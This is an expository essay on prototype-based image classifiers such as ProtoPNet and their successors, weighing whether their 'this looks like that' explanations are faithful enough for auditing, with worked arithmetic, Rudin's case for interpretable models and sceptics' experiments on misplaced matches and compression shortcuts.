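# Are prototype-based explanations faithful enough for auditing model behavior?

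## How prototype networks classify, and what an auditor asks of them

A prototype-based explanation accounts for a model's decision by pointing to an example. The model stores prototypes, which are points in its internal space, usually the encodings of training examples or of parts of them. The explanation matches part of the new input to a prototype it resembles. For example, the explanation might be that a bird is a red-bellied woodpecker because its head looks like the head of a red-bellied woodpecker in a training image. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and medical imaging has become a large application. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, counted 486 studies that use prototypes on medical images, more than four-fifths of them from 2024 or later.

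Prototype networks appeal to auditors because they classify an input by comparing it with examples, and so seem to show the reasons for their answers. An ordinary neural network gives only an answer, and methods that reconstruct its reasons afterwards may get them wrong. Whether a prototype network shows its reasons depends on how it computes its answer.

### Reasoning by cases

People often decide by matching a new situation to a familiar one. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) cites field studies of the fire service, where skilled decision makers recognise a typical case and do what usually works in it. Such studies inspired case-based reasoning in artificial intelligence, in which a program solves a new problem using records of problems already solved.

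The nearest-neighbour rule from statistics is a simpler version of this approach. It dates back to work by Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges in 1951, and it gives a new item the label of the closest item in the training data. Pointing to that neighbour and its distance is hard to fault as an explanation, because the decision depends on nothing else. But the rule has to keep every training example, and later methods tried to use fewer. Hart's condensing rule of 1968 looks for the smallest subset that still classifies the training data without error. Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen developed, moves a set of representative points until each tends to lie among examples of its own class.

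These reductions were mostly made for speed and accuracy. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, wanted a short list of examples for people to look at. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate and look for a small set of balls that covers as many points of the class as possible and as few points of other classes. Their most accurate set kept 3,372 of 7,291 handwritten digits from US ZIP codes and misclassified 2.49% of the test digits, compared with 3.09% for the nearest-neighbour rule with the full training set. It kept 493 of the 1,194 zeros but only 7 of the 1,005 ones, because people write ones much alike. Bien and Tibshirani also remark that condensing methods tend to keep examples on the border between classes, while theirs keeps examples from the homogeneous regions. A set chosen to classify well with few examples may therefore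 not be the best one for showing a person what a class is like.

An example also doesn't show how it resembles the new case. Kim, Rudin and Shah addressed this by attaching to each prototype a list of the features that matter for its cluster. Similarity in those features can be enough, just as a person who shares one's taste in horror films is a good guide to them, whatever that person thinks of cartoons. Without such a list, someone told only that "your case is like this one" has to guess how the two are alike, which is harder when similarity is measured by a neural network.

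Distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity, because a handwritten digit moved slightly to the left may end up far from the original. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses a neural network to compare images in latent space, the space of internal vectors (lists of numbers) into which the network turns its inputs. An encoder compresses a digit of 784 pixels into 40 numbers, and a decoder turns 40 numbers back into a picture. The network has fifteen prototypes in the same 40-dimensional space. It computes the squared distance from the encoded digit to each prototype, multiplies the distances by learned weights and converts the resulting totals into class probabilities. If each class has one prototype, with a weight of -1 for its own class and 0 for the rest, this is the nearest-prototype rule applied in latent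 space. Two extra terms in the training objective keep every prototype near some real example and every example near some prototype. The network classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network.

One of the fifteen prototypes decodes to a picture of a 2, but its most negative weights are for the classes 7 (-4.82) and 8 (-4.14), followed by 2 (-2.69). Since the weights multiply distances, being far from this prototype lowers a digit's score for 7 more than its score for 2. Li and colleagues find this unsurprising because a 2 looks like a 7 when its tail is hidden and like an 8 when its ends are joined. They may be right, but no one could have learned the prototype's role from its picture without also seeing the weights.

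### ProtoPNet step by step

In Li and colleagues' network, each prototype represents a whole image, and the decoder that displays the prototypes fails to produce realistic pictures when the training data are natural photographs. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) changed both what the prototypes represent and how they are displayed. Their ProtoPNet was the first part-prototype network, an image classifier that compares regions of an image to prototypes and adds up the similarity scores. They tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species.

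The first part of the network is the encoder, a convolutional network that slides small filters over the image in layer after layer. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A prototype is a vector of the same length, so cells and prototypes are points in the same latent space.

For each prototype the network then computes the squared distance d to every cell: subtract the two vectors entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. There are ten prototypes per species, hence 2,000 in all, and with 49 cells that makes 98,000 distances for a single photograph. Each distance becomes a similarity score by the formula

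score = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the score finite when d is zero. The score is highest at d = 0 and sinks towards zero as d grows. It sinks unevenly. Going from d = 0.01 to d = 0.1 costs about 2.2 points, while going from d = 1 to d = 4 costs less than half a point, so one very close match can outweigh several middling ones.

The network keeps only the largest of the 49 scores for a prototype. This score measures how strongly the prototype's pattern occurs somewhere in the photograph, and the rest of the classification does not use the pattern's location. For each class, the network then multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results. A standard function (softmax) converts the class totals into probabilities.

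A toy example with two classes and two prototypes per class shows the arithmetic. Each distance is between a prototype and its best-matching cell, and ε is small enough to ignore. The weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and -0.5 for the other, the same initial values that Chen and colleagues use.

| Prototype | Distance d | Score | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
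| A, first | 0.1 | 2.40 | +2.40 | -1.20 |
| A, second | 1 | 0.69 | +0.69 | -0.35 |
| B, first | 1 | 0.69 | -0.35 | +0.69 |
| B, second | 4 | 0.22 | -0.11 | +0.22 |
| Total | | | 2.63 | -0.63 |

Class A wins by 3.26 points, with a probability of about 96%. The one close match, to the first prototype, accounts for more than the whole lead, adding 2.40 points to A and subtracting 1.20 from B. Without that prototype, B would win by 0.57 to 0.24. Real scores are higher. In Chen and colleagues' woodpecker example, the bird's head scores 6.499 against a prototypical head of its species, and its wing scores 4.392 against a prototypical wing. Inverting the formula gives squared distances of roughly 0.0015 and 0.013.

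Training has three stages, which determine what a prototype is. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes change together while the class weights stay at 1 and -0.5. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the objective has a cluster term, which pulls some cell of every training image towards a prototype of the image's class, and a separation term, which pushes all cells away from the prototypes of other classes. The training data label only the species in each photograph, and don't identify beaks or which beaks look alike. Latent similarity, the closeness of two vectors as the model measures it, is therefore also learned, and any arrangement of latent space that separates the species will satisfy the objective.

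At this point, a prototype is a vector that doesn't correspond to anything a person could look at. The next step, projection, replaces it with the nearest cell vector from any training image of the same class. The prototype is then the encoding of a particular place in a particular photograph, so the photograph can represent it in an explanation.

Projection changes the model, so it might also change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues bound this effect for a model with m prototypes per class and class weights of 1 and 0, provided that projection moves the prototypes only slightly compared with their distance from the image. The correct class's total can then fall, and any other class's total can rise, by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 - δ)), where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that appears in the limits on the movement. A correct answer survives if the two leading classes were at least twice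 this amount apart before projection. The product inside the logarithm always exceeds 2, so with ten prototypes per class the guarantee requires a lead of more than 13.8 points and doesn't cover close decisions.

The last stage of training changes only the class weights. A penalty pushes the negative weights from -0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues prefer explanations like "this resembles a woodpecker" to ones like "this resembles a sparrow, so it is not a woodpecker". With the negative weights at exactly zero, the toy totals become 3.09 for A and 0.92 for B, and A's probability drops to about 90%. Some prototypes match background rather than birds. An optional pruning step removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes. On cropped bird photographs, the finished networks came within 3.5 percentage points of the accuracy of comparable networks without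 prototypes, and they were more accurate with two of the six encoders.

The 49 scores for a prototype form a coarse map, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph and overlays in colour as a heatmap. To make a picture of the prototype, the software applies the same procedure to its source photograph and crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle containing the pixels in the top 5% of the enlarged map. A full explanation lists, for each prototype, the marked region of the new image, the cropped picture from the training set, the similarity score and its weight. The enlarging and cropping are only for display, and the network does not use them when it classifies.

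*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes later designs that share prototypes among classes or replace the final sum with a decision tree. Most later designs still follow the pattern of encoding, comparing and displaying.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For a classifier, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the output depended on. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation may be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

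Suppose a network sorts chest X-rays into pneumonia and healthy, and most of the pneumonia films in its training data came from one hospital, whose technicians stamp a small letter in the corner. For a new patient, the explanation matches a cloudy patch of lung to a cloudy patch from a known case, which a radiologist finds reasonable. But the pneumonia score drops sharply when someone paints over the letter and doesn't change when they paint over the cloudy patch. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the network relied on the letter. The letter is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a proper reason for the decision. An explanation that boxed the letter would have seemed absurd to the radiologist, but it would have been more useful to an auditor because it would have revealed the shortcut.

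An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This matters particularly for explanations that use examples. Kim and colleagues report studies in which showing users an example case raised their confidence in a solution more than showing them the rule that produced it. That finding is about plausibility, and it is a reason for care because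 a form of explanation that people readily believe does more harm when it is wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which the two disagree. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. In medicine, at least, few people have asked this about prototypes. Le and colleagues closely examined 101 core papers and found 26 that explain decisions by explicit parts or cases, four of which tested whether the explanations were faithful.

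### What an audit needs

How faithful an explanation must be depends on what it is used for. In an audit, a model's maker or an outsider examines the model to find out whether it behaves or reasons in a way it should not. The auditor may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on a hospital's stamp, why the model misdiagnosed a particular patient, or whether the model uses any shortcuts at all, which is much harder to establish.

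In the debate about the most capable AI systems, "audit" has a wider meaning. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), it means that an independent party verifies a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information, including the internals of models. Such an audit covers the company's practices as well as its products. The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance by how much the auditor takes on trust. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels and can rule out serious deception at the highest. A similar scale suits explanations too. An explanation built into a model resembles a company's own account of its practices, which is useful but needs checking against something else.

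Checking how a model works requires evidence that would look different if the model worked differently. Suppose one bird classifier relies on beaks and another on the branches behind the bird. If the explanation for both shows a beak next to a beak, it doesn't help an auditor tell them apart, however sensible it looks. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis, and this one is equally likely under both. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues more generally that too much work on interpreting neural networks builds on intuitions about individual examples, and too little states hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

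Methods for explaining networks can return reasonable-looking results even on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects examples of this. Its title comes from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations, and the standard analysis flagged brain regions as responding to the emotions. The paper's own demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. From the model's activations on 300 sentences of film reviews, a simple classifier could still predict to some extent whether the sentiment was positive or negative, though the model had learned nothing. The basic safeguard is to run the same method on a scrambled copy of the network. If the explanation stays the same, it is not evidence of the model's actual reasons. For a prototype network, an auditor can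 also erase the region that the heatmap marks, or remove a prototype, and check whether the score changes.

### Four claims in one sentence

"This looks like that, so it is class A" sounds like a single statement. It contains at least four, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The similarity scores produced the class.
2. The marked place produced the score.
3. The likeness a person sees is the likeness the model measured.
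4. The prototypes shown are enough to account for the decision.

The claim that the scores produced the class is about the last part of the computation, which the table above works through. Chen and colleagues mean this claim when they write that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification". An auditor with access to the model can read out the scores and weights and repeat the sum.

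The winning score belongs to one of the grid's 49 cells, and the heatmap colours the pixels at the corresponding position in the photograph. To claim that the marked place produced the score is to claim that the score depended on those pixels. This claim concerns the step from pixels to grid, which *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023) examines separately from the step from scores to class. The two steps are easy to confuse when one figure shows the picture, the score and the predicted class in a row.

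The claim about likeness is that two image patches look similar to a ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a human, as Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) put it in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. The claim fails if two patches lie close together in latent space but look nothing alike to a person, or if they look alike to a person but lie far apart. A viewer may also mistake the respect in which two patches are similar. Someone who sees two striped wings side by side will probably assume that the stripes made them match, when the distance may have been small because of the colour.

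The claim that the displayed prototypes are enough concerns what the explanation omits. *This looks like what? (2025)*, a survey of part-prototype models, lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its decision layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends solely on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. "Solely on the prototypes" means on all of them, and the bird model has 2,000, but a figure can show only a handful. Even in the toy example, showing only A's closest match would account for 2.40 points of A's total and wouldn't show how close B's total was to A's.

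## The case that prototype explanations are faithful by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, helped develop ProtoPNet, the Bayesian Case Model and the digit classifier with fifteen prototypes. She makes her general case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin concludes that people should use models that need no separate explanation for decisions about bail, parole, credit and medical care, where a wrong answer can cause lasting harm.

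### Why a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People often explain a black box by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin's first premise is that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful imitation would be the original model, and nobody would need both. If an imitation agrees with the black box in nine cases out of ten, a user who can't tell which cases it gets wrong can't rely on it in any single case.

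A second model can match the original's predictions without correctly explaining how the original made them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race alone. Used as an explanation, it would wrongly imply that the original model predicted black defendants' arrests because of their race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

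Some explanations also give too little information to be useful. A saliency map colours the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive, but it doesn't show how the network uses them. Rudin prints two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Rudin's remaining premise is that interpretable models can be about as accurate as black boxes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Using interpretable models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved performance more. She also expects good interpretable models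 to exist because a finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy. If the set of such models is large and varied, it probably contains one that people can follow. Rudin offers this as a conjecture about many fields, and it gives no method for finding the model.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it applies only to imitations of a model. A narrower statement, such as "this score does not change when the applicant's postcode changes", can be exactly true of a black box without reproducing it. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust imitations, but not experiments on the model itself.

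*No silver bullet* (2023) also objects that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition and is unlikely to get one that everybody accepts. Rudin agrees that there can be no all-purpose definition and wants each field to settle its own. The dispute hardly matters for three rules about age and prior offences, which anyone can read, but it matters a great deal for photographs, because a short list of pixels would explain nothing.

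### ProtoPNet and the projection theorem

Rudin's argument about images starts from the way experts explain their judgments to each other, by pointing to parts of an image and saying why those parts matter. A network that decided by comparing parts would be interpretable in this sense, and Rudin presents ProtoPNet as one. She writes that its explanations "are the actual computations of the model", so there is no separate explanatory model that could disagree with it.

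An approximation could still enter through the picture of the prototype, if the picture showed only something near the stored vector. Projection rules this out, at the risk of changing some answers. The theorem with which Chen and colleagues limit that risk covers any image that the network classified correctly before projection. Write D for the distance from a prototype to its nearest patch in that image (the plain distance, not its square). The conditions are:

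- Each prototype has the same nearest patch in the image before and after projection.
- For some number δ between 0 and 1, every prototype of the correct class has D no greater than √(1 − δ), and projection moves it by at most (√(1 + δ) − 1) × D.
- Projection moves every prototype of the other classes by at most θ × D − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ), and ε is the tiny constant from the similarity formula.
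- All classes have the same number of prototypes, m, with a weight of 1 for their own class and 0 for the rest.

A lead of 2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) then keeps the prediction from changing. With δ = 0.5, prototypes of the correct class may move by up to 22% of D and the others by up to about 18%. For ten prototypes per class, the required lead is 16.2 points.

The required lead is larger than it needs to be. A correct-class score falls only if its prototype moves away from the patch, and the second condition limits that fall to log(1 + δ). A rival score rises only if its prototype moves closer, by at most log(2 − δ). The gap between the two classes therefore shrinks by no more than m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), which is half the stated lead. With ten prototypes per class, even this improved guarantee needs a lead of about 7 points or more. It is also hardest to obtain for the prototypes that match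 the image most closely and contribute most to the total, because the permitted movement is a fraction of D. When δ is 0.5, a prototype at a distance of 0.04 must move by less than 0.01.

The theorem is about accuracy, though people could easily mistake it for a proof of faithfulness. After projection, the network computes with the new vectors whether or not the theorem's conditions hold, so the listed scores are its real scores. If the conditions fail, the network may get fewer answers right. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, note that projection can lower performance early in training and that the effect settles down later.

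The most accurate single ProtoPNet that Chen and colleagues trained correctly identified 80.2% of the cropped bird photographs, compared with 80.5% for an ordinary network with the same encoder. Adding the class totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, on a par with some of the best networks of the time. The combined model's scores are still sums, so in principle it is as transparent as a single ProtoPNet, but it has thirty prototypes per species to inspect.

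### How later designs answered the weaknesses

Two thousand prototypes are far too many for a person to review. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point holds one prototype, and the network measures its distance to the nearest patch of the image. The image goes down both branches, with weight exp(−distance) on the right and the remaining weight on the left, so a distance of 0.1 puts about 90% of the weight on the right. Each leaf at the end of a path holds a set of class probabilities, and the prediction is the average of these sets, weighted by how much weight reaches each leaf.

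After training, the tree can send each image down a single path without losing accuracy. A pruned tree for the 200 bird species has roughly 200 prototypes, and the path for an average image includes about eight of them. The path can also show which features are absent. For example, a scarlet tanager has a red chest and a black wing, but no black stripe near the eye. Nauta and colleagues say that the tree faithfully shows its entire reasoning. However, they combined five trees to compete with ordinary networks on accuracy, so a reader has five paths to follow.

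ProtoPNet's prototypes also tend to repeat each other. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) gives an example in which six of the ten prototypes for one class showed nearly identical wing patterns. A reader would count six pieces of evidence where there was perhaps one. According to Willard and colleagues, TesNet encourages the prototypes of a class to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles in latent space. A vector can then move towards one prototype without moving towards another, so several scores are less likely to measure the same thing.

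PIP-Net is designed to bring the network's measure of similarity closer to a person's. According to Schlinge and colleagues, its training makes two altered views of the same image patch and rewards the network for assigning both to the same prototype, so the network learns to ignore whatever differs between the views. It has no stored prototype vectors, and each channel of the encoder's output maps where one prototype occurs. Class weights can only be positive, and during training, a logarithm in the class-score formula encourages each class to rely on few prototypes. *This looks like what?* points out that PIP-Net can decline to answer if nothing in the image matches a prototype. This is useful when inputs may be unlike the training data.

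ProtoViT applies prototypes to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches called tokens and let every token draw on all the others. It compares each prototype with a small neighbourhood of tokens. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured its accuracy on the bird photographs at 82.5% with a small transformer. Because tokens exchange information, a token at the bird's head may carry evidence from elsewhere in the picture. To address this, the paper proposes IsoPartFormer, in which the transformer processes each part of the object separately. It divides a bird into six parts and gives every part, and every pair of parts, its own term in the class total. Each term depends only on the pixels of the part or pair it is credited to.

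This extends faithfulness by design to the region, whereas ProtoPNet had it only for the final sum. IsoPartFormer correctly identified 91.9% of the birds, and on birds, aircraft and cars the separation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points relative to the same model with unrestricted exchange. Tomczyk and colleagues also removed parts from 200 test images and compared the effect on the output with each part's contribution according to the explanation. The rank correlation was 0.94, and at most 0.34 for each of six other designs.

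Willard and colleagues doubted that new mechanisms were the main reason for the rising accuracy of prototype networks. They used their framework, ProtoPNeXt, to train the original ProtoPNet with a systematic search over its settings. They changed only how the network measures similarity, using the angle between two vectors (cosine similarity) instead of their distance. The resulting network was more accurate on the birds than any earlier prototype network. With all six encoders, even the first angle-based models they tried were more accurate than the best distance-based ones. One of their models identified 86.2% of the birds in uncropped photographs with 253 prototypes, about an eighth of the original number.

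### Does interpretability still cost accuracy?

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that it need not. Its design fixes the prototypes before training. Each class gets five axes of the output space, all perpendicular to one another and to every other class's axes, and the encoder learns to place its evidence along them. At each location in the image, the prototypes' activations add up to a fixed total, and the network keeps each prototype's highest value across locations. It predicts the class whose five values have the largest sum. The table gives accuracy in per cent for OPAL, some earlier designs, and an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny network.

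| Design | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | 75.0 | 58.9 | 17.5 |
| TesNet | 84.6 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

OPAL beat the ordinary network on all five datasets, by 1.56 points on average. Across nine encoders, it matched or improved on the ordinary version in 39 of 45 comparisons, and its largest drop was 1.0 point. Given what Willard and colleagues found about tuning, the low figures for older designs may partly reflect how much effort went into training them. OPAL's results are harder to dismiss, and they support Rudin's premise for this kind of task.

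The evidence is more mixed elsewhere. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, retrieve whole training images as prototypes. They report that loosening the constraints that keep their explanations selective raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects, to 97.37%, but made the retrieved examples less relevant. By default, they give up some accuracy for better explanations.

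Newer designs such as PIP-Net, OPAL and IsoPartFormer drop the projection step of the original idea, so their prototypes are not encodings of particular training patches. The example pictures in their explanations are illustrations that someone looks up afterwards. An auditor can still check the final sum, but can't say that the training example in the picture took part in the decision.

### Tables, where a person can read the distance

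Rudin's argument is strongest for structured data, where each column of a table already means something. Suppose a lender's model compares applicants with past customers, and a new applicant's closest prototype is a customer who defaulted. The applicant earns $42,000, owes $9,000 and has been in the same job for three years. The customer earned $40,000, owed $10,000 and had been in the same job for one year. If the model divides these differences by 20,000, 5,000 and 4 before squaring and adding them, the squared distance is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.30, and five-sixths of it comes from time in the job. Because the model computes this distance directly from the columns, without an encoder, a loan officer can see exactly how it measured the similarity between the two people, and can object that it gives job tenure too much weight.

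This works with three columns but not with hundreds. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a position paper in favour of prototypes for tables, point out that nobody can take in a row of 500 columns at a glance. Distances between rows also tend to become nearly equal as columns are added, which makes the "nearest" prototype much less meaningful, and there is no obvious way to compare a difference in income with a difference in job title. They therefore recommend measuring distance in a network's latent space. This may well better capture what the model treats as similar, but people can no longer read the distance directly from the columns, which is what made tables the easy case.

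They address the loss with a different kind of prototype, a part of a row with explicit limits. A "luxury property" might be any home of at least 250 square metres, within 2 kilometres of the centre and built in 2020 or later. These limits show how a new case resembles the prototype, which a picture of a beak does not. Such a part could also expose a shortcut. If a credit model had a part that combined applicant numbers from 1,000 to 5,000 with applications made after noon, an auditor could tell from that alone that something was wrong.

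Both examples are hypothetical. Karolczak and Stefanowski report no experiments, and they say that networks able to discover such parts in tables generally don't exist yet. The few attempts either need hand-defined concepts, ignore column values, or serve only one medical use. Karolczak and Stefanowski also want prototypes to serve as a first look before detailed checks of individual features, a more modest role than Rudin gives them for images.

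### Where the open part of the computation begins

By Rudin's own definition, ProtoPNet still contains a black box. Its encoder is an ordinary deep network, and Willard and colleagues say that their framework can use "any black box vision model" for this component. But the prototype layer lets an auditor check every step from the similarity scores onwards. This part of the explanation is not an imitation of the model's computation, so Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply to it. The best recent designs provide it with little or no loss of accuracy.

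Willard and colleagues describe each part of ProtoPNet's reasoning as "a visible comparison followed by a simple product and sum of numbers". The product and sum are simple, but the comparison is between two vectors of at least 128 numbers each, while a person sees two pictures. Reading a high score as a match between the heads in two pictures assumes that the score came from the marked region and reflects the likeness a viewer sees. The projection theorem proves nothing about either assumption, and a network can be highly accurate even if both are false.

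## The case that the likeness shown is not the likeness computed

Sceptics accept that a ProtoPNet adds up its similarity scores as its explanation shows, but they doubt that the scores measure what a person would call similarity. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether patches that look nothing alike can get a high score, and whether patches that people can hardly tell apart can get a low one.

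They agree with Rudin that people explain their judgments by pointing to parts of an image, but such pointing helps only if the person pointing and the person looking judge likeness for similar reasons. If a network scores likeness for different reasons, its user would have to interpret the latent vectors directly.

### Why training for accuracy allows it

The smallest version of ProtoPNet's encoder reduces a photograph's 150,528 colour values to 6,272 numbers, so many different photographs must end up at nearly the same point in latent space. Training determines which ones, but the training objective has no term for how similar patches look. The encoder can therefore discard obvious differences that don't help separate species and amplify invisible ones that do. The objective also doesn't limit how far a latent vector can move when the pixels change slightly.

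High accuracy does not guarantee that the likeness shown is the likeness computed. When Carretero and colleagues removed two parts of OPAL's design, accuracy on the birds held up, but the prototypes became much less consistent in matching the same body part from one bird to the next. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, tested computer-drawn scenes in which each class was a set of three solid shapes, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone. A person would expect one prototype per shape, but ProtoPNet reached high accuracy even though all its prototypes for one class showed background. In a simpler version of the task, ProtoTree matched the edges of a cube to a sphere, though some mismatches of this kind may come from boxes drawn in the wrong place.

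Two inputs can have the same internal representation in an ordinary network and still have very little in common. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made artificial images whose activations at a chosen layer match those of a real image. If a prototype network compared inputs at that layer, it would give such a pair nearly the highest possible similarity score. According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), people asked to sort these images into 16 everyday categories could still recognise some of the images matched at early layers, but those matched at deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than chance on them. This held across more than a dozen network designs.

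The mismatch seems to come largely from the quirks of single networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that images matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable even at late layers. But a prototype network has only one encoder, so that encoder's quirks directly affect the similarity scores.

### A head matched to a stomach

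Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, each with a different encoder, and tried to move a prototype's match to an absurd place. They took a correctly classified photograph in which the network had matched a prototype sensibly, such as a head to a head. They then searched for a change to the pixels that would lower the prototype's score at the head and raise it at a chosen place, such as the stomach. The search took 40 steps and could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice.

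In their examples, the stomach of the altered bird matched the prototypical head with a very high score, in one case higher than the real head's score before the alteration. The network still classified every altered photograph correctly, which is possible because the classification ignores where a match occurs. A match to the prototypical head counts as much on the stomach as on the real head.

The attack tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 correctly classified test photographs. It succeeded on a photograph if at least one of the five ended up scoring higher at a new place than at its old one. The success rate was 99.5% with the ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Five attempts per photograph make success easier, but all five matches withstood the attack on very few photographs.

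Milder disturbances also shift the matches, which matters because an auditor who trusts the source of the images might set aside Hoffmann and colleagues' result. No camera produces noise like theirs, and they don't find the result very surprising, since carefully chosen noise fools most neural networks. In Carretero and colleagues' comparison, ProtoPNet scores only 56.7 out of 100 for keeping its prototypes on the same body part under random noise, which isn't optimised to mislead it. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three closest prototypes belonged to other species. After they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the closest was a patch of background from another species' photograph. ProtoTree's matches for the same bird did not change, so the weakness varies between designs. One bird is weak evidence, but the photographs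 in any collection vary in crop and angle.

### Compression as a hidden cue

The second experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues involves no attacker. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed the training photographs of those species to 20% JPEG quality, and left the rest alone. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding detail, which leaves faint traces called artefacts. These artefacts helped to predict the species, although they have nothing to do with birds. Something similar could happen by accident if a hospital collected scans of two diseases from two clinics with different equipment.

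The networks did well on test photographs compressed in the same way, but their accuracy fell sharply on the originals. The table gives accuracy in per cent, along with the results of a remedy in which each training photograph had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species.

| Encoder | Half the species compressed in training: same in test | Half the species compressed in training: clean test | Random compression in training: half the species compressed in test | Random compression in training: clean test |
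|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 74.70 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 76.58 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 74.59 | 76.30 |

The overall figures understate the effect. For the 100 species that were never compressed, the two test sets contain identical photographs, so the whole loss comes from the other 100. If each half supplies about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on the compressed species dropped by roughly 71 percentage points with ResNet-18. The artefacts also narrow the choice to half the species, which probably explains why this network exceeded the 75.75% that the same design reached with ordinary training.

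When Hoffmann and colleagues fed the networks the clean version of a compressed photograph, the similarity score of the best-matching prototype also fell sharply, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. In the three photographs for which they plotted the 75 highest scores, different prototypes ranked highest once the artefacts were gone.

Suppose an auditor who doesn't know about the compression looks at one of these explanations, which shows a bird's head next to a head of the same species, with a high score. The auditor would reasonably conclude that the network recognised the head, when the score depended heavily on the artefacts in both pictures. A box could draw attention to a stamp in the corner of an X-ray, because the stamp has a location. Compression affects the whole photograph, so even a perfectly placed box would enclose both the head and the artefacts.

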